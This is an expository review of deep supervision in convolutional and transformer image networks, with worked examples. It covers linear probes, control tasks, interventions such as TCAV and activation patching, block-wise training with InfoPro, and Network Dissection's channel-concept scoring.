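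A class label can be readable in a hidden layer without supervision having made it so. A layer with a companion loss should therefore be compared with the same layer in an ordinary network. Suppose an engineer adds a linear head after block 13, retrains the network, and then fits a new probe there, which has an error of 0.45. An ordinary ResNet-50 already reaches 0.51 at that point, so the head accounts for at most about six percentage points of the large improvement over random guessing.

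In Inception v3, which does have an auxiliary head, Alain and Bengio also found that separability rose gradually with depth. They had wondered whether the head might "lead" the training by becoming accurate before the main output. After about two weeks of training, the head's error was slightly lower than the main output's, but they warn that this difference might not last until the end of training. The result is compatible with the finding that heads don't speed up early training, because a head can be slightly more accurate than the main output without making it learn faster.

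Engineers who build networks with early exits can train the exits together with the trunk, like auxiliary heads, or add them afterwards to a frozen trunk, like probes. In *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?*, Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) found both approaches suboptimal. They recommended training the trunk alone first, then training the trunk and exits together.

Probes can also reveal failures that don't show up in the final loss. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately excessive network of 128 fully connected layers for handwritten digits, with a shortcut around the first half. The network could be trained only with the shortcut, and its loss then fell as expected. But the probes showed that the network had bypassed the first 64 layers, which carried no useful signal.

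### Do the same trends hold in newer networks?

The steady rise with depth seems less reliable in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) reports that the early layers of one such network gained linear separability during training and then lost some of it, whereas in convolutional networks it rises throughout training. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) tested pretrained vision transformers on new sets of images. They found that probes on the middle layers often performed better than probes on the last one, mainly because the new images differed from those used in pretraining. The right baseline for a supervised layer therefore depends on the type of network and on the images used to test it.

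Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, found that networks learn to separate broad classes before narrow ones. They trained a ResNet-50 on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and also graded its predictions by three broad groups, artifacts (522 classes), animals (398) and others (80). Mistaking a terrier for a beagle, for example, still counted as correct by group. The network reached 95% of its best group accuracy after only 6 epochs.

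Broad groups are easier to get right by luck, so Malashin and colleagues repeated the grading with random groups of the same sizes. A wrong answer would land in the right random group about 0.522² + 0.398² + 0.08² = 44% of the time. With the random groups, the network needed 64 epochs to reach 95% of its best accuracy. The early success with animals and artifacts therefore reflects real similarities between the classes.

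Malashin and colleagues applied linear probes at several points in training and found that probes on higher layers did better on both broad groups, such as animals and artifacts, and narrow classes. No middle layer came close to the top layers, even on the broad groups. The network learns the broad groups earlier in training, but these results don't support the idea that early layers separate them and later layers work out the details.

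### Information present and information used

A probe shows that a linear classifier can extract some information from a layer, but not that the rest of the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that a layer can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to recognize just one of three properties (shape, colour or texture) in images where the three varied independently. The other two properties did not help predict the right answer. Training partly suppressed information about them, but linear classifiers could still identify them from the upper layers with above-chance accuracy.

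Much of this information was there before training. In an untrained AlexNet, a linear classifier could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer. In a second set of images, each showing a large letter made up of small ones, it identified both the large and the small letters with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% by chance. Hermann and Lampinen also found that when two properties predicted the answer equally well, the trained networks favoured the one that had been easier to read before training. What a probe finds in a trained layer may therefore be due in large part to the network's design and its random starting weights.

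### Control tasks

A probe can also do well because it has learned the task itself, in which case its accuracy is little evidence about the layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a test for this using the language model ELMo. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. No language model could have learned these labels in advance, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing the label for each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

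A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so almost all of its score on the real task could have come from memorizing words. This is another reason to prefer linear probes, and the same concern applies to complex auxiliary heads like GoogLeNet's.

Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks better. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps the probe memorize.

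The method does not carry over directly to photographs, because it relies on words that appear in both the training and the test sentences, and a photograph normally appears only once. Adapting it would require another property that recurs, such as the identity of an object seen from several angles. A control task also cannot show whether the network uses the information, because it tests only the probe.

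### Interventions

To find out what the network uses, one has to change the layer and observe the final output. One way to do this is with gradients. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) trains a linear classifier to distinguish a layer's features for, say, photographs of striped objects from its features for random photographs. The classifier's weights define a direction v in the layer, along which features become more "striped". The paper then takes the gradient g of the network's zebra score with respect to the layer and computes g · v. If this product is positive, a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The paper's TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which the product is positive, so 80 out of 100 photographs gives a score of 0.8.

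A random direction can also score high by chance, so the method compares the result with the scores of random directions. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) further warns that directions for different concepts can be entangled and that a direction can depend on where in the image the concept appears.

Activation patching makes a larger change by copying part of a layer's features from one image into the network's processing of another and letting the later layers continue from there. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared this method with probing in a vision transformer that counted black shapes on a grid. The network has a set of features, called a token, for each patch of the image, and it makes its final prediction from one extra token.

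In the last layers, probes could read the total count from one shape's token with over 90% accuracy, but patching that token had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from such a token, yet copying it from an image with two shapes into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. The extra token also contained the count by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the last ones. Huang and Chang saw the same pattern in 20 pairs of images. They used one network and very simple images, so it is unclear how common such mismatches are, but the experiment shows that probe accuracy can either overstate or understate a token's effect on the answer.

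Probes and interventions sometimes agree. In another vision transformer, *From Edges to Depth* (2026) found that linear probes recovered the distance of objects best from the middle layers, and that removing a single direction from the features had large effects. Removing a direction v of length 1 from features h means replacing h with h − (v · h)v. For example, if h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then v · h is 2.6 and the new features are (1.44, −1.08), on which a probe along v gives zero.

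How one fits the probe also matters. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted probes to the language model Llama-2-7B to predict a person's birth year. They then took the features for one person, replaced the part along the probe's direction with the value for someone born in another decade, and checked whether the model's answer moved to that decade. With the probe that had the lowest prediction error, the model's answers were as far from the new decade as they were without the swap, with a mean squared error of 13.7. A probe with a penalty on large weights predicted the year less accurately, but its direction reduced the error after the swap to 7.1. A direction trained specifically to change the answer did slightly better, at 6.4.

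The reason lies in how such a probe sets its weights. If one describes the features by directions that vary independently of each other, the probe's weight on each direction is

w = c / (s + λ/n)

where c is the direction's covariance with the birth year, s is its variance, λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Take a direction the model really uses, with c = 0.5 and s = 1, and a nearly constant one with an accidental covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the useless direction. With λ/n = 0.1, they are about 0.45 and 0.01.

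Emneby and colleagues measured the prediction error on the same people they had used to fit the probe, so overfitting may explain some of the first probe's accuracy. But they found the same failure in a small transformer, where they could test every input up to a certain length and overfitting to a sample was therefore impossible. They recommend choosing the penalty's strength by how well interventions work. One could test an auxiliary head similarly by swapping the features of two photographs along the head's "truck" direction and checking whether the final prediction changes too.

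## ResNet-32 trained in blocks: clearer early features, lost information

A head can make a hidden layer better at predicting the class but make the whole network worse. *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, by Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), demonstrates this most clearly. To save memory, they cut a network into blocks and trained each block only on the loss of its own classifier, so the error at the final output reached only the last block. Ordinary training stores the outputs of nearly every layer until the gradient comes back, while training a block separately requires storing only the outputs of that block's layers.

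### Cutting the network into blocks

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-32, a small residual network, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The network consists of one convolution, 15 residual units (pairs of convolutions with a shortcut around them) and a linear classifier. They counted the first convolution as a unit and divided the 16 units into K blocks of equal length. Each block ended in a head that averaged every feature map to a single number and applied a linear classifier with softmax to the averages. The head's gradient flowed back to the start of its block and stopped there. This is called greedy training because each block is trained only to lower its own loss, whether or not that helps later blocks.

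With one block (K = 1), which is ordinary end-to-end training, the network misclassified 7.37% of the test images. The error rose to 10.30% with two blocks, 16.07% with four, 21.19% with eight and 24.59% with sixteen. The trunk had the same layers in every case, so the difference comes from the training.

Splitting the network into sixteen blocks is very restrictive. The first block is a single convolution with 16 channels, and its head receives only 16 averages per photograph. The convolution therefore learns filters whose average response over the whole image helps to tell ten classes apart. A filter for blue areas might work well, since many photographs of ships and aeroplanes contain sea or sky. A short diagonal edge might be a poor feature for this head, even if later layers could have combined it with other edges to detect a wing.

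### Three measurements of each layer

To find out what had gone wrong, Wang and colleagues froze the trained networks and measured three properties of the features at each layer.

A linear probe measured how linearly separable the features were. In the greedily trained networks, the first block or first few blocks produced far more separable features than the same layers of the end-to-end network, but separability hardly improved after that. In the end-to-end network, separability rose throughout, with the largest gains in the later layers, and eventually exceeded that of the greedily trained networks.

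The other two measurements concern mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so naming a photograph's class takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Features h that reveal the class y exactly have mutual information I(h, y) of about 3.3 bits. Features that reveal only whether the photograph shows an animal (six classes) or a vehicle (four) have about 0.97 bits. Nobody can compute these quantities directly for a real layer, so Wang and colleagues estimated them by training further networks on the frozen features.

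- For information about the image x, they trained a small decoder with two convolutions to reconstruct the photograph from the features. The better the reconstruction, the higher the estimate of I(h, x).
- For information about the label, they trained a whole new ResNet-32 to predict the class from the features, and used its test accuracy as the estimate of I(h, y).

In the end-to-end network, the estimated information about the label stayed the same from the first layer to the last, while information about the image fell gradually, so the network was discarding details that did not matter for the class. In the greedily trained networks, both estimates dropped within the first few blocks. Their early features worked better than the end-to-end network's with a linear classifier, but worse with a powerful one.

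Wang and colleagues call their explanation the information collapse hypothesis. An early block is too small to extract everything in the photograph that bears on the class, so it keeps what its own head can use and discards other information. Later blocks cannot recover the discarded information, even though a deeper network could have used some of it.

The label estimate is the more convincing of the two because a ResNet-32 can classify CIFAR-10 photographs well. If it does poorly on a layer's features, either the information is gone or a good classifier cannot easily use it. For later blocks, these two possibilities are nearly equivalent. The decoder has only two convolutions and is much weaker, so a poor reconstruction could also mean that details of the image are still present in a form it cannot decode.

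Wang and colleagues also tested the hypothesis on artificial images, so that they could control which information was relevant. They pasted a handwritten digit at one of 64 positions on a background photograph and trained separate networks to recognize the digit, its position or the background. The end-to-end networks appeared to keep all the information about their task from layer to layer, based on the estimates. Networks trained in four blocks usually had less of this information in their hidden layers, even though every block had trained on that task.

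### InfoPro: making each block pass on more of the image

If early blocks discard too much, one remedy is to reward them for keeping information. Wang and colleagues propose a loss called InfoPro (information propagation) for every block except the last:

α[−I(h, x) + β I(r\*, h)]

Here r\* stands for the information about the image in the features that is irrelevant to the label, such as the weather in a photograph of a car. The first term rewards the block for keeping information about the image, and the second penalizes irrelevant information. α sets the weight of the whole loss, and β sets the strength of that penalty.

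Since r\* is almost impossible to isolate, Wang and colleagues replace its term with an upper limit, I(r\*, h) ≤ I(h, x) − I(h, y). If the features contain 10 bits about the image and 3 bits about the label, for instance, at most 7 bits can be irrelevant. Substituting the limit gives

−λ₁ I(h, x) − λ₂ I(h, y), with λ₁ = α(1 − β) and λ₂ = αβ

which one can train with the same kinds of networks that served for measurement. The block minimizes λ₁ times the error of a small decoder that reconstructs the photograph, plus λ₂ times the loss of a head that predicts the class. The head can use ordinary softmax and cross-entropy or a contrastive loss, which makes features similar for photographs of the same class and different for others.

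InfoPro's heads also contain a convolution and a hidden layer, so they are more complex than the linear heads of the first experiment. Wang and colleagues ran an earlier method, decoupled greedy learning, with the same complex heads but no decoder, so its results help separate the effect of the heads from that of the decoder. The table gives test errors in percent, which can be compared with 7.37 for end-to-end training.

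| Blocks | Linear heads | Complex heads | Complex heads and decoder (InfoPro, softmax) | InfoPro, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.30 | 8.69 | 8.13 | 7.76 |
| 4 | 16.07 | 11.48 | 8.64 | 8.58 |
| 8 | 21.19 | 14.17 | 11.40 | 11.13 |
| 16 | 24.59 | 16.21 | 14.23 | 12.75 |

With sixteen blocks, the best version of InfoPro recovers 11.84 of the 17.22 percentage points lost to greedy training. Most of this comes from replacing the linear heads with complex ones, which lowers the error by 8.38 points. Adding the decoder lowers it by another 1.98. The decoder helps more with four blocks, where it lowers the error by 2.84 points after the complex heads lower it by 4.59. Both changes fit the hypothesis, because a head that can do some of the separating itself puts less pressure on the block to discard other information.

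In a network of four blocks, the first block did best with a small λ₂, which puts little pressure on it to predict the label, while the third benefited from a larger one. This suggests that supervising hidden layers with class labels does less damage in the later layers.

Training in blocks still does not generally match end-to-end training. InfoPro roughly matched end-to-end training with two blocks, including on ImageNet, where its ResNet-101 had an error of 21.85%, compared with 22.03% end to end, and needed about 39% less memory. But *Momentum Auxiliary Network for Supervised Local Learning* (2024) still describes a significant gap for methods of this kind.

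Making layers wider may be another way to keep information. In *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, Mansur and Zylberberg (2026) trained plain networks of four and eight convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 greedily, meaning one layer at a time. Multiplying the number of channels in the four-layer network by 32 raised accuracy by 14.76 percentage points under greedy training and by 7.97 points under end-to-end training. The greedy version finished slightly ahead, partly because the wide end-to-end network got worse late in training. In one run, the end-to-end network peaked at 77.43% and finished at 75.39%, while the greedy one reached 78.29% and stayed near there. Training used no class labels, only a loss that compares altered copies of the same photograph, so the experiment does not show that width would prevent the collapse that label-predicting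 heads cause. It does suggest that the harm from training layers separately depends on their width.

### Where ordinary deep supervision differs

In the greedily trained ResNet-32, the early features were more discriminative, but the output was much worse. Wang and colleagues write that this observation "appears incompatible with prior works like deeply-supervised nets". Lee and colleagues had argued that more discriminative hidden features should lead to a better classifier at the output.

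The two methods differ in which gradients reach a hidden layer. In block training, a weight w in the first block changes only according to ∂ℓ₁/∂w, where ℓ₁ is the loss of that block's head. In deep supervision with one head, the gradient is

∂L/∂w + α ∂ℓ₁/∂w

where L is the loss at the final output. Suppose that the output's gradient for w is −3 and the head's is 2, so that the two losses call for opposite changes. Block training uses the 2 and ignores the −3. With α = 0.3, the value in GoogLeNet, deep supervision uses −3 + 0.6 = −2.4, and the output prevails. If a head made an early layer discard an edge that the later layers needed, the final loss would rise and its gradient would push the layer to restore the edge. Block training has no such correction.

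Lee and colleagues also limited the heads' influence with their threshold and a small or shrinking α. *Mono-Forward* (2025) accordingly describes the heads in deep supervision as mainly an aid to optimization, and contrasts deep supervision with methods in which each part of the network learns from its own loss.

Block training is thus a limiting case, in which only the head, not the output, influences the hidden layers. The errors of 10% to 25% are weak evidence of how much an ordinary deeply-supervised net would lose. But in those nets too, linear separability is a poor guide to how useful a layer is to the rest of the network. The first lemma of Lee and colleagues is only that later layers can do as well as an early head, which doesn't conflict with this. In the greedy networks, the later layers did slightly better than an early head but still far worse than an end-to-end network.

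### Interference when everything trains together

The correction from the output is not always enough. In *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017) wanted networks that could stop early on easy photographs, so they needed good classifiers on hidden layers. They added one classifier to a ResNet at one of six evenly spaced positions and trained it jointly with the final classifier on CIFAR-100, weighting both losses equally. The final classifier's accuracy fell by up to 7% relative to the same network without the extra classifier, and the drop was larger when the extra classifier was placed earlier.

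Huang and colleagues suggested that the early features had become optimized for the nearby classifier and had lost information that later layers needed. They did not measure this loss, but their comparison with a DenseNet supports the idea. Each layer in a DenseNet receives the outputs of earlier layers directly, not only through the layers in between, so later layers can bypass features that an extra classifier has made less useful to them. The DenseNet's final accuracy fell much less, and the position of the extra classifier made little difference. A DenseNet also lost less accuracy in the later block-training experiments. With sixteen blocks, its error rose from 4.61% to 10.41%, while that of a 110-layer ResNet rose from 6.50% to 18.92%. The two groups are not independent, since Gao Huang led the first study and was the senior author of the second.

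How much a head interferes depends on its design. Sun and colleagues, who found that simple heads lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet, also trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 with three heads of varying complexity. Without heads, the error was 29.97%. The simplest heads, with average pooling and two fully connected layers, raised it to 31.85%. Adding one convolution to each head reduced it to 30.24%, and heads made of a few residual units reduced it to about 29.4%. Repeated runs of the network without heads varied by about 0.3 points, so only the simplest heads clearly increased the error, and the best ones reduced it only slightly.

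*Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* reports similarly small gains from carefully designed heads. On ImageNet, these heads lowered a ResNet-50's error from 23.99% to 23.87% and a ResNet-152's from 21.89% to 21.60%. The largest gain on CIFAR-100 was in a 1,202-layer network, whose error fell from 28.87% to 27.63%, though its repeated runs varied by about a point. Results were mixed for finding the same person in photographs from different cameras. On one dataset, deep supervision raised a ResNet-50's average precision from 70.3 to 72.0, but the share of searches in which the top result was correct fell from 88.5% to 88.2%.

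The same paper attributes part of the problem to conflicting gradients from the heads, which partly cancel in the layers they share. It adds a loss that makes the heads' predictions agree with one another and with the final output. Heads alone lowered the error of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet from 30.05% to 29.73%, and adding this loss lowered it to 28.71%. Interference can also harm the heads. *Confidence-gated training for efficient early-exit neural networks* (2025) describes early classifiers that remain under-trained because gradients from later classifiers shape the shared layers mainly to suit those later classifiers.

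Kubaty and colleagues found some direct evidence that joint training changes how much information passes through a network. They estimated mutual information in networks with early exits, and it was lower in the final layers, most of all when the exits and the trunk trained together from the start. This is weaker evidence of harm than the collapse in ResNet-32, because a good network also discards information on the way to its output, so a lower value does not show that anything useful was lost.

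### Starting the heads at zero

Some of the interference might come from the first steps of training, when the heads have random weights and their gradients carry little useful information. *LION-DG* (Kim, 2026) proposes starting each head with all its weights at zero. The gradient that a linear head sends to the trunk is its error multiplied by its weights, so it is zero at first. The head's own weights still receive a gradient, because their gradient depends on the features, which are not zero. These weights grow roughly linearly early in training, and the head's influence on the trunk grows with them.

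Kim compares this to a schedule that raises α from 0 to 1 and attributes that schedule to Lee and colleagues, but they lowered α on MNIST. Raising α limits the heads' influence on the trunk until they have learned something, while lowering it reduces their influence once they have learned their task and might constrain the trunk's features.

Training became faster, but accuracy did not generally improve. A DenseNet on CIFAR-10 reached 70% training accuracy 8.3% sooner, with a final accuracy of 80.59% against 81.11% for the usual random start. A ResNet was 3.6% faster, but its accuracy fell from 89.42% to 87.18%. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet was 11.3% faster with nearly the same accuracy. If random heads at the start were the main cause of interference, we would expect higher final accuracy. The results fit better with the view that trained heads cause the harm by pushing early layers to learn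 the wrong features.

### A less demanding target than the class label

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Contrastive Deep Supervision* that early layers normally learn edges, colours and other simple features that many tasks can share, and that a head trained to predict the class from them interferes with this. They use the class label only at the final output and give the hidden layers a different task. They alter each photograph twice at random, for example by shifting its colours or turning it grey, and train the heads on these layers to give similar outputs for the two versions and different outputs for other photographs.

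A head turns each version into a list of numbers z, scaled to length 1, so that the product of two such lists is 1 if they are identical. For a version i whose partner is j, the loss is

−log [ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ · zₖ / τ) ]

where k runs over all the other versions in the batch, including j, and the temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. Suppose a batch contains two versions of a cat photograph and two of a truck photograph. If the cat versions have a similarity of 0.8, each truck version has a similarity of 0.2 to the first cat version, and τ is 0.5, the fraction is 4.95 / (4.95 + 1.49 + 1.49), or about 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. The layer can lower the loss without containing anything that marks the photograph as a cat.

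On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached an accuracy of 75.30% without heads, 75.37% with class-predicting heads and 78.25% with contrastive heads. When Zhang and colleagues used the trained networks as the basis for an object detector, average precision was 37.4, 37.3 and 38.3 respectively. This is consistent with contrastive heads preserving more information that is useful for other tasks, although the difference between the first two precision figures is negligible. Class-predicting heads did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-100 they raised it in all ten networks tested, by between 0.56 and 1.52 percentage points.

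It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from training the early layers without class labels. Zhang and colleagues used two kinds of contrastive loss in most of their experiments, and one of them, SupCon, uses class labels to decide which photographs should have similar features. They also added convolutions to the heads, and more complex heads can reduce interference whatever the training target.

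A contrastive target can also lead a layer to discard information. If the head is trained to produce similar outputs for a colour photograph and its grey copy, the layer may keep less information about colour. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy, not what the layers contained, so their results do not show whether a person would find these features easier to read.

### Reading a layer that has learned to predict the label

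The main risk in reading hidden features is treating the accuracy of a head or a probe as a measure of how much the layer reveals. A layer trained to predict the label may show the label more clearly and everything else less clearly. In the photographs with pasted digits, for example, a person might want to recover the background as well as the digit. A probe for the digit alone could make a supervised layer look more readable even if the background had become harder to recover.

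The evidence for such a loss is strong when the head is the only source of training and the layer is early and narrow. In ordinary deep supervision, the evidence is mostly indirect, because most studies measure final accuracy and not what the layers contain. Comparing new probes on networks with and without heads would be more informative if the probes tested for several properties, such as position, colour and background as well as class.

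A loss of information can also help a reader understand the network. If the background is gone from a layer and no shortcut carries it past, the final decision cannot depend on it. But a linear probe's failure to find the background does not prove that it is gone, because later layers may be able to decode what the probe cannot.

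## Network Dissection: do single channels match human concepts?

Bau and colleagues designed Network Dissection to score channels one at a time, whereas the score of a head or a probe describes a whole layer. The method works on any trained convolutional network without further training, but it needs a large set of labelled images.

### How the score works

Bau and colleagues merged five existing image datasets into one, called Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled dataset"). It has labels for 1,197 concepts of six kinds: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark individual pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to a whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

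The score for a channel takes five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the channel's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold that the channel's responses exceed at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image and mark the pixels where the response reaches the threshold. For image x, call the marked pixels M(x).
4. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels L(x) that people labelled with a concept, using the ratio IoU = Σ|M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ|M(x) ∪ L(x)|. The top counts pixels in both sets and the bottom counts pixels in either. The sums run over all images that have a label of the same kind, such as an object label if the concept is "lamp".
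5. Take the concept with the highest ratio. If the ratio is above 0.04, the channel is a detector for that concept.

IoU stands for "intersection over union". Ten lamp channels add only one concept to a layer's score.

Here is a small example with three images, one channel and the concept "lamp". The numbers are pixels.

| Image | Marked by the channel | Labelled "lamp" | In both | In either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
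| 1 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 8 | 18 | 4 | 22 |

The ratio is 4/22, or about 0.18. The channel missed the lamp in the third image and marked something else in the second, but it still passes easily.

A channel can be quite a good detector even when its ratio is low, so the 0.04 cut-off is less lenient than it sounds. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a channel with a ratio of only 0.09 for "airplane". On ImageNet photographs, which the network had not trained on, a threshold on this channel's strongest response separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The exact cut-off also matters little for comparing networks, since Bau and colleagues found in 2017 that other values changed the counts but not how the networks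 ranked.

The 0.5% threshold can also prevent a channel from matching a common colour. Because a channel marks only about 0.5% of all pixels, its ratio for a colour that covers a fraction p of them cannot exceed 0.005/p. If grey covers more than an eighth of the pixels, even a channel that responds only to grey will fail. A looser threshold can make channels match common colours too easily. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* describes two channels that respond most strongly to paintings and to horses, but both match "brown" best when the threshold is loose.

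### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues asked paid raters to check Network Dissection's labels for channels in an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. For each channel, raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from other people and some from Network Dissection. The comparison covers only channels that people had been able to describe.

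| Convolutional layer | Channels people could describe | Human phrase accepted | Network Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The labels are much less reliable in the early layers, where Broden has too few words for what the channels respond to. This makes it harder to use them to test deep supervision, which acts on early and middle layers. Lee and colleagues' only picture of more intuitive features also comes from a first layer. If few early channels match a concept, the reason may be Broden's limited vocabulary more than the channels themselves.

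### Layers, architectures and training tasks

Channels in deeper layers match more complex concepts. Of the 57 first-layer channels that people could describe, 36 responded to colours and 19 to textures. In the fifth layer, 114 of 194 such channels responded to objects. The 2020 study found a similar pattern in VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers. Its last convolutional layer had detectors for 51 kinds of object and 22 parts, while the layer two steps earlier had detectors for 28 kinds of object and 25 parts. These counts can't be compared with those from 2017 because Bau and colleagues had switched to a 1% threshold and to labels from a segmentation model, a program that outlines objects.

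*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* ranks ResNet first by number of concepts detected in the last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more concept detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, perhaps because recognizing a scene requires recognizing several objects in it.

GoogLeNet is the only one of these designs that came with auxiliary heads, but its fourth place isn't evidence against deep supervision, because the networks also differ in depth, filter sizes, shortcuts and number of channels. Width alone can change the count considerably. When Bau and colleagues replaced AlexNet's fully connected layers with averaging and tripled the channels in its fifth layer, they found many more concepts at nearly the same accuracy. The scored layer also lies above both of GoogLeNet's heads, so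 it received no gradient from either, and the heads could have affected it only through the layers below.

Human raters don't reproduce Network Dissection's ranking of networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people images that a channel responds to strongly and images it responds to weakly, then asked which of two new images would get the stronger response. They tested nine models, including a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet, and found none easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The results may disagree partly because the study averaged over channels from many layers, whereas Network Dissection counts the different concepts in one layer, which gives wide layers higher scores.

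The training task also affects which detectors form. AlexNets trained without human labels, for example to solve jigsaw puzzles or predict the sound that goes with a picture, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input had no colour. Bau and colleagues suggest that detectors form for concepts that the task requires. If so, a companion loss could change which detectors a layer has, because it gives the layer a second task.

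They also varied the training of one AlexNet. Three runs that started from different random weights produced similar numbers of detectors. Removing dropout produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalization reduced the number of detectors significantly, even though accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. They guess that batch normalization makes it easier for training to rotate the channels into mixtures.

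Detectors can also change when the training objective does. When an AlexNet trained on ImageNet was trained further on scenes, only 139 of the 256 channels in its fifth layer kept their concept. One channel switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. In Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the heads stopped contributing after a quarter of the training, so any detectors they had helped produce could have changed by the end.

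### Mixing the channels

Single channels deserve special attention because, in AlexNet's fifth layer, they matched concepts better than random mixtures of channels did. Some earlier work had suggested that mixtures would match just as well, but rotating the layer, which mixes its channels, removed 80% of the distinct detectors. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations and found that the count fell further as the rotation grew.

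A network can classify images about as well from rotated features, which are mixtures of the original channels, as from the channels themselves. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* describes an AlexNet whose top three layers were retrained from scratch on the fifth layer's features. Accuracy was 51.7% with rotated features and 51.9% with the original ones.

An auxiliary head can adapt in the same way. Let z be the list of channel values that a linear head receives, and w its weights for one class, so that the class score is w · z plus a bias. A rotation is a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, where I is the matrix that leaves every list unchanged. If the features become Qz and the weights become Qw, then

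(Qw) · (Qz) = wᵀQᵀQz = w · z

‖Qw‖² = wᵀQᵀQw = ‖w‖²

Suppose a layer has a lamp channel with the value 3 and a wheel channel with the value 1, and the head's weights for "living room" are 2 and −1. The score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Rotating the features and the weights by 45 degrees turns them into about (1.41, 2.83) and (2.12, 0.71). The score is still 5, and so is the sum of the squared weights, but each channel now depends on both lamps and wheels.

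Every class score stays the same, so the hinge or cross-entropy loss does too. The penalty ‖w‖² is also unchanged, so the whole companion term of Lee and colleagues stays the same. A linear companion loss therefore does not by itself favor nameable channels.

When a head is attached directly to a convolution, as in Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, plain gradient descent adds no preference for one rotation of the features over another. Rotating the features also rotates their gradient, so training that starts from rotated filters and head weights ends with rotated versions of the same filters and weights. Ordinary weight decay, which penalizes squared weights, doesn't change this.

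The argument also applies to some complex heads, such as GoogLeNet's, which begin with average pooling and a 1 × 1 convolution. Averaging rotated feature maps gives the same result as rotating the averaged maps, and the 1 × 1 filters can rotate to match, so everything after them receives the same input as before. The argument does not apply to a head that begins with ReLU or max pooling, because these steps act on each channel separately, and the maximum of a mixture of channels is generally not the same mixture of their maxima.

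A few other choices also break the symmetry. A penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights would be 3 in the example before the rotation and about 2.83 after it. Adam, a common training method, breaks the symmetry by scaling the step for each weight separately, and losses that target each channel directly break it too.

The larger limitation is that deep supervision trains the trunk along with the head. A companion loss could train an early layer to distinguish trucks from cats, which might require information about wheels. The trunk's ReLU might then make a separate wheel channel more likely. Any tendency towards separate channels must come from the ReLU, the pooling and the rest of the network, and the head might strengthen or weaken it.

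### What ReLU contributes

ReLU makes the channels mathematically special. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies which linear changes to the features before a ReLU have an equivalent linear change after it. The only ones are reordering the channels and multiplying each by a positive number.

A rotation fails this test. For example, ReLU turns the values (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Later layers cannot in general undo the difference, because ReLU has discarded different information in each case.

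Godfrey and colleagues confirmed this in a five-layer network for CIFAR-10. They changed one layer before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell much less after they reordered and rescaled the channels than after they rotated them.

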